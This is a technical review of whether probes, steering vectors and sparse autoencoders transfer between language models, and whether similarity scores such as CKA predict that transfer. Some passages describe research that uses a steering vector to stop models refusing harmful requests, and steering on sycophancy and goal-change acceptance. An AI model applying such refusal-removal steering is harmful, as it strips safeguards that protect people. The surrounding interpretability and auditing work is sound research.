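In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes and steering vectors between three instruction-tuned models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B), using one rule for probes and another for steering vectors, and measured how much of their effect remained. They took activations from the last token of each text, at a layer just before the middle of the model. The two main concepts were truthfulness, tested with true and false answers to 817 questions, and sentiment, tested with 2,000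 positive and negative reviews.

For each concept they built a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, Σ hardly matters and w_λ points nearly along Δμ. As λ shrinks, w_λ turns towards the discriminant but doesn't quite reach it, because the models have more dimensions than there were examples, so Σ has no inverse. λ is given in multiples of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension.

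Steering vectors usually have larger effects when applied more strongly, so a fair comparison has to hold their side effects equal. The paper measured each vector's side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions after 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It then compared all directions at the same small divergence. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The paper acknowledges that vectors with equal side effects on neutral text may not disturb the model equally on the task.

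Within each model, the best probe was never the best steering vector. Probing peaked near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is nearer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but this seems to come from using different texts for the two tasks. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect. Directions nearer the mean difference still steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

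To connect the models, the authors fitted affine maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, separately in each direction. They then calculated two retention ratios:

probe retention = (AUROC of A's probe in B − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

steering retention = (effect in B of A's mean difference) / (effect in B of B's own mean difference)

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
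|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. However, nine cases are inconclusive under the paper's criteria, which were fixed in advance and count 0.8 or more as strong sharing and less than 0.5 as weak. Two sentiment cases show strong sharing for both probes and steering. Only the transfer from Llama to Gemma on truthfulness shows strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. The paper describes the difference between probes and steering as a tendency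 in three models.

Even this tendency is uncertain, because the two ratios measure different things. AUROC can't rise above 1, which makes probe retention look higher. A probe that loses a third of the separation between the groups still keeps about 85% of its above-chance AUROC here. Measured by separation, probe retention drops to 65–79% and exceeds steering retention in 9 of 12 cases instead of 11. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

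The choice of steering vector also matters. In all six pairs, the source model's sentiment direction at 10τ had more effect in the target model than its mean difference for sentiment did. Some of the loss may therefore come from using the mean difference rather than from steering itself.

A third concept supports the authors' reading. They trained probes to detect questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct, and steered the models towards saying "I don't know". These probes were further from the ceiling and kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC when transferred, while the transferred mean difference achieved 30% to 79% of the target's own increase in abstentions on uncertain errors. The probes transferred better in all six pairs on either scale.

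A transferred vector can also work without resembling the target model's own. For sentiment, the mean differences from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. This is probably because most of Gemma's mean difference lies along dimensions that have little to do with sentiment; as a probe, it has an AUROC of only 0.63. The transferred vectors do align with Gemma's directions at smaller λ, where the covariance adjustment suppresses those dimensions. A low cosine between two models' steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that transfer will fail.

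### Would a rotation have been enough?

Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the two rules. Probes transferred by the steering rule did worse in all 12 cases and almost completely failed in the four where Gemma was the target, with retentions between −0.10 and 0.17. Mean differences transferred by the probe rule steered less well in all 12 cases, and those from Gemma had almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

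As another control, the authors replaced their affine maps with the best rotation, fitted by the Procrustes method on the same neutral texts. Because the models differ in size, this is more precisely a rotation into or out of a subspace. With a rotation, the two rules give the same vector. For probes, the rotation did about as well as the affine map in 10 of 12 cases, with retentions of 0.80 to 0.95. It did worse for sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, with retentions of 0.57 from Llama and 0.76 from Qwen, compared with 0.86 and 0.91 under the probe rule.

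A rotation is usually enough for reading these concepts, even between model families, which is encouraging for a programme based on rotation-invariant geometry. This doesn't show that the activations themselves differ only by a rotation, because a probe can tolerate a good deal of distortion as long as the two groups stay on the right sides of the threshold. If the activations did differ only by a rotation, and the fitted maps were accurate, using the wrong rule would have done no harm.

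Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotation, so their control doesn't show whether a rotation is enough for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does steer with one. It fits the rotation on one set of concepts that two models share, then steers the receiving model with vectors for other concepts. The comparisons include the receiving model's own vector, a random direction and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs. The paper concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. However, its concept vectors are not mean differences of activations, so it doesn't show whether a rotation would be enough to steer with Sadeghi and Becker's vectors.

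### What each kind of transfer requires

Reading a feature with a probe requires the least. B's activations must linearly encode the value that A's probe measures, and the reverse map must recover that value accurately, though it can have large errors elsewhere. On the concept texts, Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in the target's activations, yet the probes kept over 80% of their performance.

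Transfer still requires some common frame of reference, even between models whose activations have the same number of dimensions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) copied probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 4,096 dimensions, and got an average AUROC of 0.64. The average rose to 0.84 when the probes instead used each activation's relation to 300 reference inputs that both models had processed.

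**Intervening** requires an accurate forward map for the steering vector, and B's later layers must respond to the altered activation as A's do. The relation a_B = M a_A + t does not guarantee that they will, because researchers establish it on activations from ordinary inputs, and steering produces different ones.

Suppose someone makes model B by copying model A and fine-tuning only the later layers until B never refuses. At an early layer the two models' activations are identical, so every similarity score is perfect and A's refusal probe gives the same readings in B. But if B's later layers no longer use the refusal direction, adding it to B's activations won't make B refuse. Similar geometry at one layer is therefore not sufficient for steering to transfer. The probe still detects requests that A would refuse, but it no longer predicts what B will do.

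Successful steering doesn't show that a probe will work either, so a researcher who wants to use both has to test each one. Gemma's mean differences are poor probes even in Gemma, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. In Llama and Qwen, the probe rule gives AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58, yet the steering rule gives vectors with 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own steering vectors.

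**Reusing a dictionary** means transferring a whole SAE, which requires applying both rules to thousands of features at once. Each row of the encoder W_enc works as a probe and each column of the decoder W_dec works as a steering vector, so the SAE for B has encoder W_enc N and decoder M W_dec, with adjusted constants. If M and N are exact inverses, every latent has the same strength in B as in A.

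Reconstruction quality can still change. As Yao and colleagues note, the error a − â becomes M(a − â), so only rotations and reflections preserve the size of every error. In the example above, an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate grows to 1 in B. An SAE that best balances accuracy and sparsity for A may therefore balance them poorly for B.

Differences in model size also limit transfer, since an SAE from Gemma-2-2B can represent at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. When Chen and colleagues transferred one without further training, the share of unexplained variance rose from 21% in the smaller model to 42% in the larger. A single steering vector that works after transfer provides no evidence about the dimensions that such an SAE misses.

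**Reusing an account of the algorithm** requires the models' computations to correspond, as well as their activations. Let F_A be the function that takes A's activations at one layer to those at a later layer, and F_B the same for B. With one transfer map for each layer, the condition is

F_B(M₁a + t₁) ≈ M₂F_A(a) + t₂

Moving an activation from A to B and then computing in B must give about the same result as computing in A and then moving the result to B. If both maps are accurate on ordinary inputs, this condition already holds for those inputs, so checking it there provides no new information. The informative tests use activations edited by the researcher, along with the intermediate steps that the account describes.

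Suppose B makes the two checks from the burglary example, topic and purpose, in the opposite order to A. Both models may still represent the same words before the checks and the same decision to refuse after them. Accurate maps at those two points would let a probe, a steering vector and perhaps a whole SAE transfer, but the account of A would still be wrong about B. To detect the difference, one could remove the topic information between the two checks and see whether each model still assesses the purpose. Similarity scores such as CKA and SVCCA can't replace this experiment, because they compare activations recorded without intervention.

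## How well do features transfer between real models, and does similarity predict it?

Most transfer experiments on real language models use a small and a large model from the same family. These models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and probably much of their training data, so the experiments test the assumption where it is most likely to hold.

### From a small model to a large one

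Chen and colleagues fitted affine transfer maps for three pairs of models: Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran 180,000 web texts through both models in a pair and minimised the squared error between mapped and actual activations. They matched a chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score.

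They first tested the maps by stitching the two models together. One model's early layers produce an activation, the map converts it, and the other model's later layers use the result to predict the next token. The loss is the average negative log probability of the actual next token, so lower is better.

| Early layers → later layers | Loss of the second model alone | Loss when stitched | Increase |
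|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → Pythia-160m | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia-160m → Pythia-70m | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

Stitching from the small model to the large one raises the loss more than the reverse in every pair, and the stitched model always does worse than the small model alone. The gap is wide for Gemma (a loss of 3.28 against 2.52), where the stitched model typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that Gemma-2-2B does. So even within a family, an affine map loses much of the information that the larger model's later layers use.

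Whole SAEs also transferred too poorly for an auditor to rely on them without further training. The share of variance they left unexplained rose from 17% to 52% when transferred between the Pythia models and from 11% to 39% between the GPT-2 models. Replacing Pythia-160m's activations with the transferred SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 2.16, compared with 0.36 for the original SAE on Pythia-70m.

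A transferred SAE is still a useful starting point for training a new one. An SAE that started from the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160m than one that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation for fitting the map, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run, but it assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. By the paper's estimates, training that SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the large model's. If both had to be trained, the transfer would therefore save roughly 18% to 30% of the total computation. For SAEs with few latents, fitting the map can take more computation than it saves.

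A latent may not keep its meaning after transfer, even if the transfer reduces the compute needed for training. Chen and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 by measuring how much each latent contributed to the next-token prediction before and after transfer, and correlating the two over many tokens. To separate latents for sentence structure from latents for meaning, they had another model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, and counted latents that were active on every version as structural. A latent for the last comma in a list would count as structural, but one for food would not. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. This is a problem for auditors because refusal and deception are matters of meaning.

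Even a latent that transfers may have an additional effect in the new model. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it could still switch off a head, but it also switched attention on, and they could not explain why.

Probes transferred better. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m's full activations was about as accurate on Pythia-160m as a probe trained there. Probes that used only 1 to 50 SAE latents still beat random latents on most datasets, but they worked poorly on the datasets about programming code and language. Retraining these probes on Pythia-160m with the same transferred latents restored nearly all the accuracy, so the latents still contained the information but the old probe weights no longer suited them. Retraining needs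 labelled examples in the new model, which is part of the work that transfer should save.

### Steering succeeds for German and fails for Czech

The steering experiment used the two Gemma models and 20 European languages. For each language, Chen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for texts in that language and for their English counterparts. They then steered the models' responses to 163 English prompts and counted how many were in the target language. Without steering, at most 1% were. The table gives the results for nine of the languages.

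| Language | Gemma-2-9B: own vector | Gemma-2-9B: vector from 2B | Gemma-2-2B: own vector | Gemma-2-2B: vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |
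| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The split is clearest in Gemma-2-2B, where all of the model's own vectors worked to some extent (19% to 85%). Vectors from Gemma-2-9B reached 48% to 79% in eight languages and at most 9% in ten others, with only Danish and Polish in between.

Languages that are common in web text transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text, which probably contained too little Czech or Latvian for the map to learn where those directions go. They suggest a similar reason for their weaker results when steering instruction-tuned models to follow formatting instructions. The steering vectors for that task come from the end of a chat prompt, which contains special markers that never occur in ordinary web text.

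Surprisingly, the small model's French vector steered Gemma-2-9B far better than Gemma-2-9B's own French vector did. The same was true for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. A transferred vector can therefore outperform a model's own, and dividing the transferred vector's result by that of the model's own vector can be misleading. Chen and colleagues cap this ratio at 1, so Polish counts as a perfect transfer to Gemma-2-9B even though each vector produced Polish in only about 1% of responses.

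### Refusal, and two other kinds of map

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the burglary example. They hypothesize that an affine map relates the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They computed the vector difference between a model's average activations for 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, and used it to stop the model refusing harmful ones. GPT-4.1 rated the responses as harmful or harmless. When transferred in either direction between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector.

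This is encouraging, but each measurement averages only 15 responses, and Bello and colleagues first searched for layers where steering worked in both models. They also wrongly added the map's constant term to the transferred vector, which can change the vector's direction.

Their second test used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as secrecy. They steered Gemma-2-9B with its own vector and with one from Gemma-2-2B, measured its preference for one answer each time, and found that the two sets of preferences correlated highly on most tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model answers the same questions in both cases, so the correlation would be exactly 1 even without steering. A better test would correlate the changes in preference that the two vectors cause.

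Bello and colleagues also tested feature geometry directly. They fitted a linear map from the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B to those of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, and took a remaining error of about 114 as strong evidence that the two sets are close to linearly related. The sizes of the tables suggest otherwise. Each SAE has 16,384 directions. If each has length 1, as is usual, the table for Gemma-2-2B has a total size of √16,384 = 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared size by chance, and leave an error of

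128 · √(1 − 0.22) ≈ 113

So the fit is no better than chance. This is expected, because the method pairs the first direction in one SAE with the first in the other, and the two SAEs number their features independently. The paper reports larger errors for random matrices, but those matrices may just have had larger entries. The SVCCA of 0.70 that Lan and colleagues computed for this pair of models after matching features is much better evidence of similar feature geometry.

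Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between two models' "unembedding" vectors for 100,000 shared tokens, which doesn't require running either model. A language model has one unembedding vector per token and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the final activation. They then applied the map to steering vectors from earlier layers. They used vectors from the 1B and 3B models to steer Llama-3 8B on behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept changes to its goals. As they increased the steering strength, the effect in most cases followed a similar curve to that of the 8B model's own vector. Transferred vectors also made GPT-2 models less toxic on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

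A map between token vectors can work at earlier layers because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Part of an added steering vector therefore remains in the final activation, where it makes tokens whose unembedding vectors point the same way more likely. Steering toxicity may require little more than this. A behaviour that depends more on how later layers process the activation might transfer less well.

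According to Bello and colleagues, concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues in 2025 got mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder. Oozeer and colleagues also fitted their map on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors. This makes transfer easier, because the map can learn the behaviour in question, but it also makes successful transfer weaker evidence of a shared geometry. A nonlinear map can also convert one model's activations into another's when their distances and angles differ greatly. The two studies differ in both map and data, so comparing them does not show which matters more.

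### Fine-tuned models

An auditor often wants to know whether an analysis of a published model still holds after someone fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuned model starts from the published model's weights, so one can try the original SAE on it without a transfer map. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs usually transfer from a base model to its chat version. The first Gemma-2B was an exception, and its chat version's weights were unusually far from the base model's.

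A student project extended this test to two more specialised models, one fine-tuned on mathematics and one on Python code. It first measured the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations for the same tokens, then applied the base model's SAE to both.

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma-2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
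| Explained variance (R²), base → fine-tuned | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Added loss when reconstructions replace activations, base → fine-tuned | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

A negative R² means that the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. Similarity and transfer clearly go together here, which is consistent with the graded claim, but these are only two cases. The Gemma model had also gone through an extra round of training, because its makers started from the chat version. The cosine between raw activations falls even if fine-tuning merely rotates them, so it does not measure geometry. The SAE's performance might have recovered with a rotation, but the students did not try one.

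Even in the Gemma model, about 10% of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8 between the two versions, so some features can transfer when the SAE as a whole does not.

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trains a probe for truthfulness on each attention head and compares the resulting scores, both between models related by fine-tuning and between unrelated models. The scores for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different families, correlated at only 0.10. Rotating one model's probe weights to fit the other's improved the match, but it remained weaker than within families.

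### Measuring similarity and transfer on the same models

The experiments so far mostly test whether transfer works. Testing whether more similarity goes with better transfer requires measuring both on the same models. In 2026 a newcomer to interpretability, working alone, posted such a study on a forum. It measures similarity between six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using debiased CKA on 10,000 texts at nine layers per model.

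| Pair | Same family? | Mean CKA over all layer pairs | Highest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 0.605 | 0.914 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 0.112 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | no | 0.100 | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | no | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | no | 0.052 | 0.181 |

None of 500 random shuffles of the inputs reached the observed scores, so the similarity between families is weak but real.

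The study then transferred probes in the first two pairs, using linear maps fitted on general text. Between the Llama models, a probe for sports news reached 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained on the larger model. A sentiment probe reached only 67% to 75%, depending on the map, compared with 86% for one trained on the larger model. From Gemma to Qwen, the sports news probe reached 71%, a toxicity probe reached 64%, and the sentiment probe was at chance (50%).

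The more similar pair had better transfer, but one pair of each kind cannot show what caused the difference. The Llama models share a tokenizer, which could explain both their higher similarity and their better transfer. Their CKA was highest between the two first layers, where the models have barely begun to process the text and the score mostly reflects how they represent individual tokens. Separating the effects of tokenizer and geometry would require pairs that match in one but not the other.

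The map from Gemma to Qwen, which has about 3.5 million coefficients, may also have been poor. When the author fitted it on the news texts instead of general text, accuracy fell from 71% to 50%, even though fitting on the task should help. The post is also inconsistent about the direction in which the probe moved. Failure with one badly fitted map doesn't show that no good map exists between the two models.

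Some probes do transfer between larger models from different families. Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment probes kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance between families. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tested probes that relied on shared reference inputs. These worked between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on datasets of harmful and toxic conversations, which are close to an auditor's concerns. Directly copied probes for the correct label were near chance there, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61. Probes based on reference inputs can only work in a second model if its activations relate to those inputs in a similar way, so this result supports a link between activation geometry and transfer.

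Several differences could explain why the small models did worse:

- The larger models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and are instruction-tuned.
- Sadeghi and Becker used layers just before the middle of each model, while the forum study used late layers of Gemma and Qwen, because CKA was highest there.
- The forum study measured accuracy, which depends on the probe's threshold, while AUROC does not. If the map shifts every review towards "positive" by the same amount, accuracy can drop to 50% while the AUROC stays at 1.

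Given the last point, the sentiment probe in the small models may have lost less than its accuracy suggests. It also isn't clear whether the contrast supports the graded claim. It does if the larger pairs have a CKA of 0.5, but if their CKA is also about 0.1, their good transfer at low similarity counts against the claim.

A shared tokenizer and shared training texts cannot fully explain successful transfer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses language models that each learned a single language, such as English, French or Japanese. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models on news text, then tested it on facts. In a prompt about a capital city, they replaced the other model's activation with the English model's rotated activation for a country. This moved the second model's answer towards the right capital. For comparison, replacing activations within a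 single model succeeded 76% to 98% of the time. The researchers reported each language at the layer where the rotation did best relative to the controls, which makes the result look stronger, but they didn't refit the rotation for this task.

### Similar scores with different results

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether similarity is enough for an intervention to work. Three of its four models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) read text from left to right, as most language models do. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that reads in both directions. The transfer maps were small nonlinear networks.

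In the first test, the map had to bring one model's activation for a question closer to the other model's activation for the same question than to its activations for 19 other questions. It succeeded 45% to 50% of the time between the left-to-right models, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which is the rate expected by chance. In the second test, Cárdenas Piepereit put the mapped activation into the receiving model while it was generating text and checked whether the text was closest to the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, it was in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when he used the activation for a different question. It never was for the two pairs with Mistral as the receiver, although their activations were about as similar as those of Qwen2 and Phi-3 and they had done just as well on the first test.

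The experiment is small, with 30 trials made up of ten questions run three times each. Its one positive result only just reaches significance, and its criterion for success is strict. The results still fit the earlier argument that an intervention's effect also depends on the receiving model's later layers.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret, and a correct prediction from CKA may be luck. CKA at the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 between the left-to-right models and about 0.01 between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, so it correctly singled out the pair that failed the first test. The nearest-neighbour score did not, because its values for pairs with FLAN-T5 overlapped with those for other pairs. However, CKA between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was 0.81 when both had random weights, far higher than for the trained models. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values in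 trained models, which dominate the score. Chance probably also contributes, since plain CKA is high for unrelated data when there are few inputs, and these comparisons used only 24 pairs of words or concepts.

In the Gemma-2 models, too, some steering vectors transferred despite a low similarity score. Lee and colleagues compared the angles between token embeddings (the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens) across models of different sizes. These angles matched well within the GPT-2 family and for most Llama-3 models, but poorly within Gemma-2. Lee and colleagues did not try to steer Gemma-2, but Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues both transferred some steering vectors between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their maps used activations from later layers, so the embeddings were probably the wrong place to measure similarity.

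### One score for many features

Even a well-chosen similarity score for a pair of models cannot distinguish the features that transfer well from those that don't. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors for German and Czech from the same layer of the same model and transferred them with the same map. Any similarity score for the source and target layers is therefore the same for both languages, yet one vector worked almost perfectly and the other had no effect. The difference was smaller for the Llama models in the forum study, where a news probe kept nearly all its accuracy and a sentiment probe lost much of it.

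A single similarity score for a pair of models could still predict the average success of transfer over many features. But an auditor who wants to know about refusal would need a measure for that feature, for example how accurately the map predicts activations on texts in which the feature varies. Lan and colleagues give separate scores for concepts such as emotions and countries, which is closer to what she needs, but they did not test whether those scores predict transfer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the known predictor of success is how common a language is in web text, which reflects the data used to fit the map more than the similarity of the models.

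Chen and colleagues always used the layer with the highest SVCCA, so they never observed transfer at low similarity. This also limits what we can conclude about pairs from their results. Repeating the experiment with deliberately mismatched layers would be an easy way to test the graded claim, since the similarity would change while the tokenizer and training data stayed the same.

Pairs of models are not independent observations when they share a model. Ten models form 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so one unusual model can create or hide a trend. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) gives an example from a study of how probes transfer between 17 languages. Treating each pair of languages as an independent observation would have given a p-value of 0.0006, but treating each language as the independent unit left no significant effect.

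The same work found that, even before transfer, the probes were less accurate in languages that differ more from the others, and at chance in four of them. Poor transfer to those languages could therefore be due to a poor probe rather than a different geometry. The same problem arises with Gemma-2-9B in Latvian, where its own steering vector has no effect, so the failure of a transferred one is not evidence about similarity. A fair test of the graded claim would have to exclude such cases.

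## Does a network's geometry fix what it computes, or its function fix the geometry?

Two language models usually differ in size, training data and behaviour, so it is hard to tell which difference a similarity score reflects. In a very small network, researchers can hold the function fixed and vary the geometry, or the reverse, and calculate what happens to a probe or a steering vector.

### Two layers and two inputs

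A two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ maps an input x to a hidden activation h = W₁x, then to an output W₂h = W₂W₁x. Its function therefore depends only on the product W₂W₁, while its hidden geometry depends only on W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the product.

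Take the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). In network A both layers are the identity matrix, so the hidden vectors equal the inputs and the cosine between them is 0. Network B has the first layer diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10, and the second layer diag(0.1, 1), which reverses this. Both networks simply return their input. But B's hidden vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is

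(10·10 − 1·1) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

Two inputs that are at right angles in A are nearly parallel in B. The distance between them is 2 in both networks, so scores that first subtract the average activation, such as CKA, can't detect the stretching from these two inputs alone. If we add the inputs (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the CKA between A and B is 0.71.

The difference in geometry doesn't prevent transfer, because the map M = diag(10, 1) takes every activation in A to the corresponding one in B. The two transfer rules therefore convert every probe and steering vector exactly. A researcher who doesn't know M can recover it by regression from the two original inputs alone. A rotation would not be enough, because the best rotation for the four inputs leaves all coordinates unchanged. The probe (1, 1), which gives 2 and 0 on the two original inputs in A, would then give 11 and 9 in B.

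A and B are a counterexample to the claim that transfer requires similarity if "similar" means a high CKA, but not if it means a high CCA, because by that measure they are perfectly similar.

Networks C and D both have the identity as their first layer but differ in their second. C has the readout (1, 0), so it outputs the first coordinate, and D has the readout (0, 1), so it outputs the second. Their hidden vectors are identical, so every similarity score is perfect. But C outputs 1 for both inputs, while D outputs 1 for one and −1 for the other, so only D's output distinguishes them. A probe for the second coordinate gives the same readings in both networks, but adding the steering vector (0, 1) to the hidden activation changes D's output by 1 and leaves C's unchanged. The probe therefore transfers but the steering vector does not, as with the model whose later layers no longer used the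 refusal direction.

Two networks can also compute the same function even when no map transfers every probe from one to the other. Suppose we change D's first layer to set the first coordinate to 0. The output stays the same, but a probe can no longer recover that coordinate's original value. An auditor may well want to know about a concept even if the model doesn't need it for the outputs she has compared.

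### Which solutions have a fixed geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out all the ways a two-layer linear network can minimize squared error on a task, provided its hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of its input and output. They divide these solutions into four classes, some of which contain others, and ask whether the training data alone determine the similarity matrix (the inner products between the hidden activations of every pair of inputs).

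| Class | What the solution minimises, besides the training error | Similarity matrix fixed? | Possible cosine in the two-input example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no | anything between −1 and 1 |
| Least-squares | the size of the product W₂W₁ | no | anything between −1 and 1 |
| Minimum representation norm | the size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | yes | 0 |
| Minimum weight norm | the size of W₁ and of W₂ | yes | 0 |

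Size here means the sum of squared entries. A least-squares solution differs from a general one only in that its output ignores input directions that never occurred in training. Its hidden geometry is almost as unconstrained as a general solution's. For example, one least-squares solution was chosen so that its hidden activations, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant. Its similarity matrix has plenty of structure, none of which comes from the task.

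Minimising the weights removes this freedom. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretching and another rotation, so let the least-squares solution be W₂W₁ = USVᵀ, where S holds the amounts of stretching. The solutions with the smallest weights are

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where R is any rotation or reflection into the hidden space. Each layer does half of the stretching. R makes the individual coordinates arbitrary, but it cancels in the inner products, because RᵀR = I, so all these solutions have the same similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call such a geometry task-specific, and one that depends on the choice of weights task-agnostic.

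Two networks can compute the same function with different geometries, even when both geometries are task-specific. In one example, a network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable) from a random input vector for each item. In the solution with the minimum representation norm, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden activations. In the solution with the minimum weight norm, the similarities between hidden activations reflect both the hierarchy and chance resemblances between the random inputs.

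### Why noise in the weights matters and noise in the inputs does not

Braun and colleagues show that requiring a network to cope with noisy inputs does not rule out the odder geometries. Adding noise ξ to the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Networks A and B have the same product, so they are equally sensitive to the noise. Errors on new data also depend only on the product, so good generalisation is not evidence of a task-specific geometry in these networks.

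Noise in the weights is different. If every weight in the two layers changes by a random amount, the errors are

W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂h + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

where Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ are the changes to W₁ and W₂. Large readout weights amplify the noise in the first layer, and large hidden activations amplify the noise in the second. Suppose each weight's noise has variance σ². For the input (1, 1), the first two terms have an expected squared size of

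2σ²·(‖W₂‖² + ‖h‖²)

In A, this is 2σ²·(2 + 2) = 8σ². In B, it is 2σ²·(1.01 + 101) ≈ 204σ², about 25 times as much. The third term is the same for both. Weight noise affects a network least when the two sources of error are balanced. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, the networks that achieve this balance are exactly the solutions with the minimum representation norm, whose similarity matrix is fixed.

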